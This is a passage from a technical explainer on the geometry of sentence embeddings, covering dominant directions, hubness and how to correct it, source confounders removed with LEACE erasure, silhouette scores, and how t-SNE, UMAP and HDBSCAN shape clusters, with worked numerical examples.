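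However, removal both ends the dominance of a few directions and deletes whatever information they held, which may itself have interfered with comparisons of meaning. For example, Rajaee and Pilehvar found that two uses of a verb in BERT were on average slightly farther apart when they differed only in tense (14.9) than when they differed only in meaning (14.2). After they removed the dominant directions in each cluster, the order reversed (10.3 for tense and 10.5 for meaning).

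Parupudi's averages suggest that both effects matter. Before removal, cosine had a mean correlation of 0.324 on the crowded encoders, and the best alternative measure was 0.055 higher, at 0.379. After removal, cosine had 0.417 and the best alternative was about 0.007 higher, at 0.424. The alternatives therefore improved by about 0.045, roughly half as much as cosine. If they had been unaffected by the dominant directions, and those directions had held nothing that interfered with the task, removal shouldn't have helped them.

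The random control shows that losing ten dimensions isn't enough to produce the result. It doesn't show whether the top ten directions are harmful because of their variance or their content, because ten random directions in a 768-dimensional space hold only about 1.3 per cent of the variance on average, far less than the top ten in a crowded space.

*How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) explains that the standard removal method centres the vectors, by subtracting their mean, before it discards the top directions. If Parupudi's test also did this, some of cosine's improvement could come from centring. The random control would account for that only if it used the same centred vectors.

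A stronger test would keep the information in the dominant directions but shrink them to the size of the others. Another test would add a random coordinate with a large variance to the embeddings of a well-spread encoder. Cosine similarity would get worse because most similarities would depend on random numbers, and the size of the drop would show how much harm dominance does by itself.

### Which models are affected

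Contrastive training usually produces a well-spread space. In Parupudi's study, nine of the ten contrastively trained embedding models were well spread, and eight of the nine language models without such training were crowded:

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Mean cosine | Variance in the largest coordinate | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.002 |
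| Mistral-7B | No | 0.466 | 3.2% | 0.004 |
| E5-Mistral | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% | 0.008 |
| BERT | No | 0.549 | 1.5% | 0.064 |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.445 | 0.5% | 0.068 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Yes | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.028 |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.2% | 0.124 |
| MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.4% | 0.370 |

E5-Mistral and multilingual BERT are the exceptions. E5-Mistral's embeddings are crowded together despite its contrastive training, and alternatives to cosine similarity improved its results. Multilingual BERT's embeddings are well spread even without contrastive training, and the alternatives didn't help.

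The 1 per cent boundary is somewhat arbitrary. If every coordinate had an equal share, 1 per cent would be about 8 times that share in a model with 768 coordinates but 41 times in one with 4,096. SFR-Embedding-Mistral falls on the well-spread side and BERT on the crowded side, although SFR-Embedding-Mistral's IsoScore is less than half of BERT's.

The newest encoders in the study date from 2024, so it can't show whether every current model's embeddings are well spread. Geometry also depends on training settings, not just the type of model. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and studied mainly the matrix that turns internal vectors into word scores. Larger batches consistently spread this matrix over more directions, but didn't reliably improve performance. None of the geometric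 measures the paper examined reliably predicted performance, so an uneven space doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad.

Cosine similarity is a reasonable default for an embedding model with contrastive training. In the raw internal states of a language model, a few coordinates can reach values in the thousands, so an analyst should first calculate the share of variance in the largest coordinate and in the first principal component, using the corpus being analysed. Parupudi tested only comparisons between pairs of short texts, but the same check matters for k-means. A coordinate with 41 per cent of the variance accounts for an average of 41 per cent of the squared distance between two sentences, so k-means may divide a corpus mainly along that coordinate.

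## Sentences that are near neighbours of too many others

Even when no coordinate dominates the distances, a few sentences can appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of hundreds of others, while many appear in none. Researchers call the first group hubs and the second antihubs. Hubs usually lie close to the centre of a corpus or cluster, so they tend to be very different from the outlying sentences that have the top activations.

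### Counting neighbour lists

The k-occurrence of a sentence x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other sentences that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each of the n sentences has k nearest neighbours, so the k-occurrences add up to kn and their average is exactly k. One sentence can exceed the average only if others fall below it.

The four bread sentences show how the count works. With k = 1, there are four places to fill:

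| Sentence | Distance from the centre | Nearest neighbour by distance | N₁ by distance | N₁ by dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | 2.4 | the cake question | 2 | 0 |
| "Baking bread." | 3.4 | "How do I bake bread?" | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I bake a cake?" | 1.0 | "How do I bake bread?" | 2 | 1 |
| "What does 'bread' mean in this song?" | 5.9 | the cake question | 0 | 3 |

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured hubness by the skewness of the k-occurrences:

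skewness = mean of (Nₖ(x) − k)³ / σ³

Here σ is the standard deviation of the k-occurrences. The skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around k, as they are here when neighbours are chosen by distance. It is large and positive if a few items have very high counts. When neighbours are chosen by dot product, the counts differ from their average by −1, −1, 0 and 2. The mean cube and the variance of these differences are both 1.5, so the skewness is 1.5/1.5^1.5, or 0.82.

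### Why central sentences become hubs

The squared distance between a sentence y and a candidate neighbour x is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, where both vectors are measured from the centre. The term ‖y‖² is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on ‖x‖² − 2x·y. The dot product depends on how well x matches y, but ‖x‖², the candidate's squared distance from the centre, does not depend on y, so it helps or harms the candidate equally in every sentence's list of neighbours.

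If x and y each have d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, ‖x‖² has variance 2d and 2x·y has variance 4d. One third of the variance in ‖x‖² − 2x·y, which determines the ranking, therefore comes from ‖x‖² and is unrelated to how well the two sentences match.

This share is the same in every dimension, but it matters little when there are few dimensions. Ten thousand points in three dimensions are packed so densely that a point's nearest neighbours are very close to it, so a point at the edge has neighbours at the edge. In 768 dimensions every point is far from every other, and a point's nearest neighbours are those that combine a fairly good match with a small distance from the centre.

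Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences with 768 such coordinates, and each list holds a sentence's ten nearest neighbours. In a Gaussian approximation, a sentence at the typical distance from the centre appears on about one list. A sentence 5 per cent closer appears on about 90 lists, and one 5 per cent farther away appears on fewer than 0.01 lists on average.

Radovanović and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian data. If one point is a fixed number of standard deviations closer to the centre than another, its mean distance to the rest of the data is smaller, and this gap grows with the number of dimensions. When the outer point is typical and the inner point is two standard deviations closer to the centre, the gap is about 0.6 in 3 dimensions and 0.96 in 100, while the standard deviation of the distances from the outer point stays near 0.85.

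An analyst therefore can't eliminate hubs by deleting a few faulty items. Salvy and colleagues point out that if the most central points are removed, the next most central become hubs. They also show that hubs disappear when points are spread evenly over a sphere, because no point is then more central than another. They favour a more general explanation, in which a point's neighbours tend to lie towards denser regions and neighbour counts accumulate there. Real embeddings can keep their hubs after being scaled to length one because they don't cover the sphere evenly.

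### Tests on artificial and real data

Radovanović and colleagues took 10,000 Gaussian points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others, which is its k-occurrence. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. The rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the centre was −0.05 in 3 dimensions but about −0.87 in both 20 and 100, so the central points were the hubs only in the higher-dimensional spaces.

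They then examined 50 real data sets. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the values within each coordinate removes the dependence between coordinates and so raises the intrinsic dimension. This increased the skewness of most high-dimensional sets. Both results suggest that hubness depends on how many directions the data actually vary in. In six text collections represented by word counts, the skewness ranged from 1.2 to 8.8.

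Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole set. In a small collection of newsgroup posts, k-occurrence correlated at −0.42 with distance from the overall centre and at −0.70 with distance from the closest cluster centre. This comparison is somewhat biased towards clusters, because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. A hub at the centre of a cluster may be representative of the cluster's subject, so a high k-occurrence doesn't by itself mean that the neighbour lists are wrong.

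### High activations but no neighbours

The song question is no other sentence's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance, which makes it an antihub. But by dot product it is the nearest neighbour of all three other sentences, and it has the highest activation along the second coordinate. Being far from the centre lowers a sentence's rank in Euclidean neighbour lists but makes an extreme activation more likely.

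One sentence should therefore be able to rank in the top ten for dozens of neurons and appear in no other sentence's neighbour list. This is a deduction from two results on different data. The Quora study counted places in top-activation lists, and Radovanović and colleagues counted places in neighbour lists.

The Quora count was consistent with a model in which outlying sentences lie 1.45 times as far from the centre as the rest. With 768 independent coordinates, the distance from such a sentence to another would have to fall about 12 standard deviations below its average for the outlying sentence to be among the other's ten nearest neighbours, which practically never happens. With a few dozen effective dimensions, it would have to fall by far fewer standard deviations. Outlying sentences can also be neighbours of one another if they share an unusual form or are copies of the same text.

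When the query is a sentence, its vector usually contains a large part of the corpus mean, which favours candidates close to that mean. The mean has no such effect on rankings along a neuron's direction. Scaling all vectors to length one doesn't remove this difference, although it makes distance and dot product give the same neighbours.

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) reports the closest measurement. In a collection of 18,846 newsgroup posts, 268 were empty or contained only spaces. Of these, 252 did not appear in any other post's list of ten nearest neighbours, as expected of outlying texts, but ten appeared in more than 100 lists each.

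Ties probably explain this pattern. Posts without text should all have the same embedding, so each has many others at distance zero, and a search that breaks ties in a fixed order puts the same ten posts on all their nearest-neighbour lists. The result is therefore weak evidence about isolated outlying sentences. Nielsen and Hansen also didn't measure activations.

Ties also make another possible test unreliable. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* includes comparisons of texts by dot product, and about nine texts often appear on nearly all of the 50,000 nearest-neighbour lists. But the paper converts the dot products to probabilities before ranking the texts. Almost all of the probability for each text then goes to the text itself, and the values for the other texts are so close to zero that their order may be arbitrary.

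An analyst could test this properly by removing duplicates, counting how often each sentence appears in the neuron lists and in the neighbour lists of the same corpus, and comparing the two counts.

### Two ways to reduce hubness

Local scaling judges each distance by what is normal for the two items involved. In the version that Salvy and colleagues describe, the steps are:

1. For each item i, find its K nearest neighbours and calculate μᵢ, its mean distance to them.
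2. Divide the distance between items i and j by √(μᵢμⱼ).
3. Rank the neighbours again by the scaled distances.

A central item has a small μ, so dividing by it increases the item's distances relative to those of isolated items. In the bread example with K = 1, μ is 1.41 for both baking questions, 3.00 for "Baking bread." and 6.71 for the song question. The song question's distance to the cake question becomes 6.71/√(6.71 × 1.41) = 2.18, and its distance to "Baking bread." becomes 8.94/√(6.71 × 3.00) = 1.99. Its nearest neighbour is now "Baking bread.", and the k-occurrences change from 2, 0, 2 and 0 to 2, 1, 1 and 0. The counts are more even, but the new neighbour is no closer in meaning.

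Salvy and colleagues repeated the scaling until μ was equal for all items. This reduced hubness more than the other methods they compared on all 17 pairs of data set and embedding model. A related method, mutual proximity, uses all distances instead of the nearest few. It turns the distance between x and y into the probability that each is a close neighbour of the other, based on the distribution of distances from each. If x is close to everything, being close to y raises this probability only a little.

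The other approach changes the vectors themselves. Nielsen and Hansen call their method f-norm:

1. For one coordinate, draw as many random values from a standard Gaussian distribution as there are texts.
2. Give the smallest draw to the text with the smallest value, the next smallest to the next, and so on, so that the order stays the same.
3. Repeat this for every coordinate.
4. Scale each vector to length one.

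Every coordinate then has a mean near zero before the final scaling. That scaling puts all texts at the same distance from the origin, but the coordinates can still be correlated, so the texts needn't cover the sphere evenly. New texts change the ranking within each coordinate, and Nielsen and Hansen reran the method on the old and new texts together.

### Results on Sentence-BERT

Nielsen and Hansen tested these corrections by classifying texts according to the labels of their nearest neighbours. Besides skewness, they reported the robinhood score, which is approximately the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to change hands to give every text the same k-occurrence. The averages for four widely used pretrained embedding models on the newsgroup posts are:

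| Correction | Classification error | Skewness | Robinhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 9.3 | 0.37 |
| f-norm | 31.2% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Mutual proximity | 28.9% | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| Both | 28.9% | 2.0 | 0.30 |

Lower skewness is poor evidence that a correction has improved the neighbours. Mutual proximity removed about one error in twelve, although it increased the skewness. F-norm cut the skewness by three quarters but hardly changed the error.

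The empty posts probably explain much of this mismatch. Ten texts with k-occurrences of around 260 could add five or more to the skewness of a collection this size. Mutual proximity left ten of the empty posts on more than 100 neighbour lists each. F-norm assigns different draws to identical values, so it would artificially separate the empty posts. After both corrections, all the empty posts had k-occurrences between 4 and 17. An analyst should remove empty and duplicate texts before measuring hubness.

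The four models had a skewness of about 2 on news stories and Yahoo Answers questions, and the combined correction lowered the error there by at most 0.3 percentage points. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 models of their own, and the combined correction reduced the error wherever these had a skewness above 3. They suggest this threshold as a rule of thumb for when to correct. However, the newsgroup posts, which have the highest skewness, have the lowest robinhood score (0.37 on average, compared with 0.58 to 0.59 for news and 0.68 to 0.69 for Yahoo Answers). Nielsen and Hansen note that the scale of this score differs between corpora, so it is more useful for comparing corrections on the same corpus.

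F-norm also limits the influence of outlier dimensions, so the drop in errors after applying it may not be due to fewer hubs. Mutual proximity changes only the distances, so its improvement is better evidence that hubs cause errors.

### Harmless hubs in next-token prediction

Some hubs reflect a real difference in how often items should appear. *Prediction hubs* treats the ten most probable next tokens after a text as that text's nearest neighbours. It examined five models with about seven or eight billion parameters, each on 50,000 short texts from three corpora.

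The skewness of k-occurrence, the number of texts for which a token is in the top ten, was above 40 in every case. Each model had at least one token with a k-occurrence above 10,000. The leading hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". Tokens that were more frequent in the corpus tended to have a higher k-occurrence, with rank correlations of at least 0.63. For Pythia on texts from the Pile, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies in the Pile but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books, so the hubs depend on the kind of text.

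When Pythia's top prediction on the Pile was a hub, it was correct 39 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens. This shows that predicting hubs is usually reasonable, but not that hubs improve the model, since common tokens may be easier to predict.

Comparing the same models' vectors for whole texts gave a different result. With last-token vectors and Euclidean distance, 404 of the 50,000 Pile texts each appeared on at least 100 nearest-neighbour lists for Pythia, and 85 did for Llama 3. Scaling the vectors to length one reduced these numbers to 156 and 34. The hubs appeared on the lists of texts with unrelated meanings. When vocabulary items were compared with each other, the hubs were mostly items such as long runs of spaces and broken word fragments.

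A correction that makes all items equally popular would be wrong for next-token prediction, because "the" follows more texts than "zebra". It makes more sense when each query has its own matching item, as in a search for the image that fits a caption. In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a method that lowers an image's score according to its similarity to a bank of sample captions gives every image the same total probability over the bank. The correction works less well when the sample captions differ too much from the images being searched.

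### Neighbour lists, graphs and outlier scores

An analyst who retrieves the ten most similar examples for each of a thousand sentences may find the same central texts in many of the lists. Long texts that cover several subjects tend to lie near the centre, so they are likely hubs in a corpus of mixed lengths. Antihubs never appear in the lists, even if one is the only other text about a rare subject. The analyst can detect both problems by counting how many different texts the lists contain.

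In a neighbour graph, each sentence links to its k nearest neighbours, but a hub can have hundreds of incoming links. If the analyst ignores the direction of the links, clustering methods that use the graph can merge two subjects into one group because a hub lies between them. Keeping only links between sentences that are among each other's k nearest neighbours limits every sentence to k links, but it leaves antihubs with none, so they drop out of the groups.

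Outlier scores based on the distance to the kth neighbour still work in principle, and Radovanović and colleagues found that points with high scores tend to have low k-occurrences. But a k-occurrence of zero isn't enough to call a sentence an outlier. In the Gaussian corpus with 10,000 sentences, between a third and a half would appear in no other sentence's list of nearest neighbours, and most of those lie at ordinary distances from the centre. Hubs can also be outliers in another sense, because few points in a high-dimensional space lie as close to the centre.

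### Hubs that may speed up search

Large databases often find neighbours by searching a graph of linked vectors, moving closer to the query at each step. HNSW, a widely used index of this kind, adds sparse upper layers so that searches can start with long jumps. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) removed these layers and found almost the same speed and accuracy on data sets of up to 100 million vectors. On two large sets, removing them also cut peak memory use during construction by 38 to 39 per cent.

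They propose that hubs replace the missing layers by connecting distant parts of the graph. Their tests define hubs as the 5 or 1 per cent of vectors that searches visit most often, rather than by k-occurrence. Searches visited these vectors mainly in the first 5 to 10 per cent of their steps. On several data sets, hubs also linked to other hubs more often than non-hubs did.

The evidence that hubs are responsible is weaker than the evidence that the layers are unnecessary. With the 5 per cent definition, hubs showed no significant tendency to connect to one another on two of the five real data sets tested. With the 1 per cent definition, the tendency was significant on all five but small on the same two. Munyampirwa and colleagues found that removing the layers caused no consistent loss of speed on any group of benchmarks, so a flat graph may not need strong hubs to work.

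A database can keep search fast and still improve its neighbour lists by collecting a few hundred candidates with the uncorrected graph and using local scaling only to rank them. Each stored item needs one extra number, its μ. The query's own μ doesn't matter because it changes all the candidates' distances by the same factor.

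## What clustering recovers: source, style or topic

Sentences can lie close together because they share a source, a language or a format rather than a topic. These shared properties are confounders for an analyst who wants to find topics, and they can be strong enough to determine the clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues could tell which of four corpora a sentence came from using only its BERT embedding. Even in contrastively trained embedding models, differences between sources can outweigh differences between topics.

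### Why k-means returns the source

Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of newspaper articles and bill summaries, and half of each are about health and half about defence. The first coordinate of each embedding is 1.5 for articles and −1.5 for bill summaries, and the second is 1 for health and −1 for defence. The corpus then forms four tight groups at (±1.5, ±1).

K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest error, which is the mean squared distance between the items and their cluster centres. With two clusters, the main candidates are:

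| Clusters | Centres | Error per item |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and bills | (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) | **1.00** |
| Health articles and everything else | (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, −0.33) | 2.17 |
| Health and defence | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2.25 |

Every text is 1 away from its centre when the clusters follow the source, because only the topic varies within them, and 1.5 away when they follow the topic. The error and the variance between the cluster centres always add up to the total variance, here 3.25. Minimising the error therefore means choosing the split that separates the centres most, whatever property causes the separation.

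K-means can also return clusters that match the topics. If the starting centres are (0, 1) and (0, −1), every text is already nearest to the centre of its own topic, so the clusters don't change. But analysts usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error, so here they would discard the clustering by topic.

Asking for more clusters helps only partly. With three clusters, the lowest error comes from splitting one source by topic and leaving the other whole. With four, each cluster contains one topic from one source, and an analyst who notices that two of them are about health can merge them.

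*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why real embeddings separate sources so strongly. Developers often fill each batch of contrastive training with texts from a single source. The model can then reduce its loss without comparing an article with a bill, and training therefore does little to pull the two sources together.

### Erasing a known source

If an analyst knows each text's source, linear erasure can remove that information from the embeddings. Fan and colleagues use LEACE, which changes the embeddings as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the source better than by guessing.

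For two sources, let c be a number that marks the source of each text, μ the mean embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings and s the covariance of the embeddings with c. The general formula then reduces to

x̃ = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s]

The vector s points along the difference between the two source means. The fraction estimates how strongly a text's embedding indicates one source or the other. The method subtracts that multiple of s, after which both sources have the same mean. In the example with articles and bills, erasure sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so k-means with two clusters now separates health from defence.

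Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models on two tasks. In the first, they pooled American bills, newspaper articles and executive orders and ran k-means with 21 clusters, the number of policy categories in the data. They scored the result by purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The second task used pairs of texts about the same court case or news event, from different sources or in different languages. They scored it by recall@1, the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is their partner.

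| Texts | Model | Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| All three policy sources | GIST-small | Purity | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | Recall@1 | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | Recall@1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
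| Swiss cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | Recall@1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Purity rose for every model and every combination of policy sources, though sometimes only slightly. Even at the highest purity after erasure, 0.549, 45 per cent of the texts were in a cluster where another category was more common, so source was a large obstacle but not the only one. In the Swiss results, erasing the language brought German and Italian summaries of the same case together for E5-large, a multilingual model that already placed them in corresponding positions. MiniLM learned mainly from English, and erasure can't supply the knowledge of German and Italian that it lacks.

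Recall@1 tended to improve more where PC1 held more of the variance (r = 0.79), which fits the k-means example. Removing PC1 was less reliable and sometimes gave worse results than no correction. It also badly damaged performance on other retrieval tasks, while LEACE left it almost unchanged.

Erasure needs enough texts for each label. In a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each, erasing outlet information did not improve retrieval.

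### When erasure removes topic as well

If newspapers write mostly about health and bills deal mostly with defence, the source label also contains information about topic. Let c = ±1 denote the source and z = ±1 the topic, with correlation r. Erasing the source then moves a text from (1.5c, z) to (0, z − rc), which removes part of the topic too.

With r = 0.6, 80 per cent of articles are about health and 80 per cent of bills are about defence. The second coordinates after erasure are:

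| Group | Share of corpus | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Health bills | 10% | 1.6 |
| Health articles | 40% | 0.4 |
| Defence bills | 40% | −0.4 |
| Defence articles | 10% | −1.6 |

Health articles are now 1.2 away from health bills but only 0.8 from defence bills, which share neither their topic nor their source. This reversal happens whenever r is above 0.5. Two clusters would still separate the topics here because all the health texts lie above zero, but a little noise would mix the two largest groups. If r is 1, no difference between the topics remains.

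Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasing source can distort topic when the two are related. The Swiss summaries almost entirely avoid this problem because the same cases appear in every language, so language barely predicts subject. This is rarely true of collections of articles and bills. An analyst who knows the topics of some texts can fit the eraser on a sample with the same mix of topics from each source, which makes r zero in that sample, and then apply it to the whole corpus.

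### Erasure without labels

Since k-means often finds the confounder, its clusters can serve as substitute labels when the source is unknown. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested this idea. They ran k-means on the pooled embeddings, chose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, and erased cluster membership with LEACE. They compared this with removing PC1 and with erasing the true labels:

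| Method | Swiss cases, E5-small (Recall@10) | US cases, E5-small (Recall@10) | US cases, MiniLM (Recall@10) | Policy texts, E5-small (purity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.492 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.242 |
| PC1 removed | 0.897 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.318 |
| Clusters as labels | 0.969 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 0.320 |
| True labels | 0.969 | 0.800 | 0.749 | 0.352 |

On the Swiss cases, the clusters matched the three languages so closely that they worked as well as the true labels. Three languages differ along two directions, so removing PC1 alone wasn't enough. Removing the second component too raised Recall@10 to 0.968.

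MiniLM's clusters for the US cases hardly matched the three sources. Their adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for E5-small. How well clustering recovers the sources can therefore depend on the embedding model, even when the texts and clustering method are the same.

The main danger is that the clusters already follow topic, and erasing them would remove the topic information the analyst wants. Kiepura and colleagues needed the true labels to tell whether their clusters matched the confounder, and they didn't study confounders that correlate with topic. An analyst without labels should at least read a sample of texts from each cluster before erasing anything.

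Erasure can help even when it is incomplete. After the true labels were erased from the Swiss summaries, a linear classifier could barely identify the language. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a text in the right language above one in another, was 0.577, where guessing gives 0.5. A small neural network still achieved 0.923. Two groups can have the same mean but different shapes, and a nonlinear classifier can use the difference.

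Removing more of the confounder can also make topics harder to find. On the policy texts, a linear classifier identified the source less well after a broader method based on a sparse autoencoder (AUC 0.713) than after the cluster method (0.879), but purity was also lower (0.263 against 0.320).

### Invoices that cluster by vendor

Sometimes the confounder is a name that occurs in every text. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) studied 2,168 invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm. Accountants had assigned each invoice to one of 12 categories, such as motor repairs or telephone bills. The researchers embedded the invoices with MiniLM, ran k-means with up to 60 clusters and kept the cluster count with the highest silhouette score. That count was between 54 and 60.

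Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how closely the clusters match the vendors and the accounting categories. It is 0 if an item's cluster gives no information about its label and 1 if each determines the other. The NMI was above 0.8 for vendors and between 0.5 and 0.6 for accounting categories.

This gap probably overstates the difference, because a mismatch in the number of groups lowers NMI. Even if each of 60 equal clusters contained only one of 12 equal categories, the NMI would be about 0.76 under the usual normalisation. With hundreds of vendors and only 2,168 invoices, the NMI for vendors would also be well above zero by chance. The finding is still plausible, since every invoice includes the vendor's name but not the category.

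Vendor clusters can be useful because most vendors sell one kind of thing. Assigning every invoice to its vendor's most common category worked better than a linear classifier on the original embeddings. This method worked badly for new clients with unfamiliar vendors, and it often failed to separate ordinary purchases from those recorded in a director's loan account, which can have identical invoices.

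Format also affects how similar embeddings are. When Ceccherini and colleagues added field labels such as "Vendor Name:" to every invoice, the mean cosine between MiniLM embeddings rose from 0.28 to 0.50. If only some invoices had the labels, for example because two offices used different software, those invoices could form their own cluster.

Ceccherini and colleagues got the least meaningful clusters from the CLS token vectors of DeBERTa, a language model without contrastive training. When the text listed the items on each invoice, DeBERTa's highest silhouette score, above 0.6, came from two clusters that only separated long vectors from short ones. MiniLM's clusters for the same texts grouped the invoices by vendor but scored only about 0.3.

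### What a silhouette score can show

The silhouette of an item compares two distances. Let a be its mean distance to the other items in its cluster, and b its mean distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a whole clustering is the average of the items' scores. It is close to 1 if the clusters are small and far apart, and negative if most items are closer to another cluster than to their own.

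In the example with articles and bills, the silhouette score is 0.70 for clustering by source and 0.46 for clustering by topic, so choosing the higher score would give the same wrong answer as k-means. Four clusters, one for each combination of source and topic, have a score of 1.

Clusters can have a high silhouette score without a gap between them. Suppose items are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and we cut the line in the middle. An item at position x in the left half has a mean distance of a = x² + (0.5 − x)² to its own cluster and b = 0.75 − x to the other. The average silhouette is 0.63, although there are no natural groups. In DeBERTa's CLS vectors, one direction held at least 80 per cent of the variance, so a score above 0.6 is about what an arbitrary cut would give.

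A low silhouette score doesn't rule out clear groups either. Suppose two groups have 768 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and their centres are 10 apart. The groups are ten standard deviations apart along the line between their centres, so they have almost no overlap. But the other 767 dimensions add a large amount to every distance, so the typical distance is 39.2 within a group and 40.4 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.03.

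The silhouette is most useful for comparing different clusterings of the same embeddings. It shows whether items are closer on average to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, but not why.

### Clustering on a map

Many analysts reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions before clustering them. The popular tool BERTopic does this with UMAP, then looks for dense regions with HDBSCAN. As *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025) explains, BERTopic describes each cluster by words that are frequent there and less common in the others. Analysts also draw two-dimensional maps with UMAP or the older method t-SNE and identify groups by eye.

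T-SNE starts by giving every other item j a weight as a neighbour of item i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The analyst chooses roughly how many neighbours should count, and the method adjusts σᵢ for each item accordingly. It then averages the two directional weights for each pair. Weights on the map are proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and the method moves the points until these weights match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP also starts from each item's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and pulls neighbours together while pushing other pairs apart.

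These steps explain why cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are unreliable on the maps. A cluster's size on the map doesn't reliably reflect its original size because σᵢ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, which evens out the clusters' spread. Relative weights are practically zero for distant items, at e⁻¹⁸ for an item 6σᵢ away and e⁻⁵⁰ for one 10σᵢ away, so moving a distant cluster even farther away in the original space hardly affects the map.

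Gaps in a t-SNE map can also mislead because adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map. It multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for t-SNE's weights by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the weights stay the same. For example, two groups with squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them have a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the silhouette to 0.04, but t-SNE draws the same map.

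Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with arbitrarily weak separation. They also show that tiny changes can produce completely different maps when all the distances are nearly equal. In one test, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1 per cent and got strikingly different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable in this test.

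However, t-SNE is insensitive to a constant added to every squared distance, which can be an advantage in many dimensions. Independent noise adds roughly such a constant, as in the example with 768 coordinates, so t-SNE may reveal real groups that are almost undetectable with the silhouette. A gap on a t-SNE map may therefore be real, but its width doesn't show how well separated the two groups are in the data.

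Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured how well two-dimensional maps preserve the original neighbourhoods. In a test on a million web passages embedded with BGE-base, a variant of t-SNE kept the most of each passage's ten nearest neighbours out of seven maps, at about 31 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components best preserved the broad layout, measured over neighbourhoods of 30 to 50 per cent of the corpus, but scored only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

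T-SNE preserved neighbourhoods of up to about 150,000 passages (95 per cent interval 79,000 to 222,000) better than principal components did, but it preserved larger ones worse. In this corpus, t-SNE is therefore better for finding passages similar to a given one, and principal components are better for seeing which large subjects are far apart. This doesn't always hold, since t-SNE was better at both scales on one of the twelve large data sets. Reducing embeddings to five or ten dimensions before clustering should preserve more structure than a two-dimensional map, but some distortion remains.

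Maps can also break up a continuous range. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP, and to a lesser extent t-SNE, split a gradual path of cell development into separate pieces. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compared clusters of a radio receiver's activations with and without UMAP. Using UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without it there were 139, which were easier to interpret but covered fewer samples (19,000 rather than 24,000). Neither study used text, but sentence embeddings can also vary gradually, for example from formal to informal.

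### How sentences become "noise"

Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave sentences out. It works in four steps:

1. For each item, find the distance to its mth nearest neighbour, where m is a small number that the analyst chooses. This distance is large in sparse regions.
2. Define the separation of two items as the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and each item's value from step 1.
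3. Link the items into a tree by these separations, and remove the links one by one, starting with the longest.
4. Keep the groups that last longest as links disappear, provided they have a minimum size. Label every remaining item −1, or noise.

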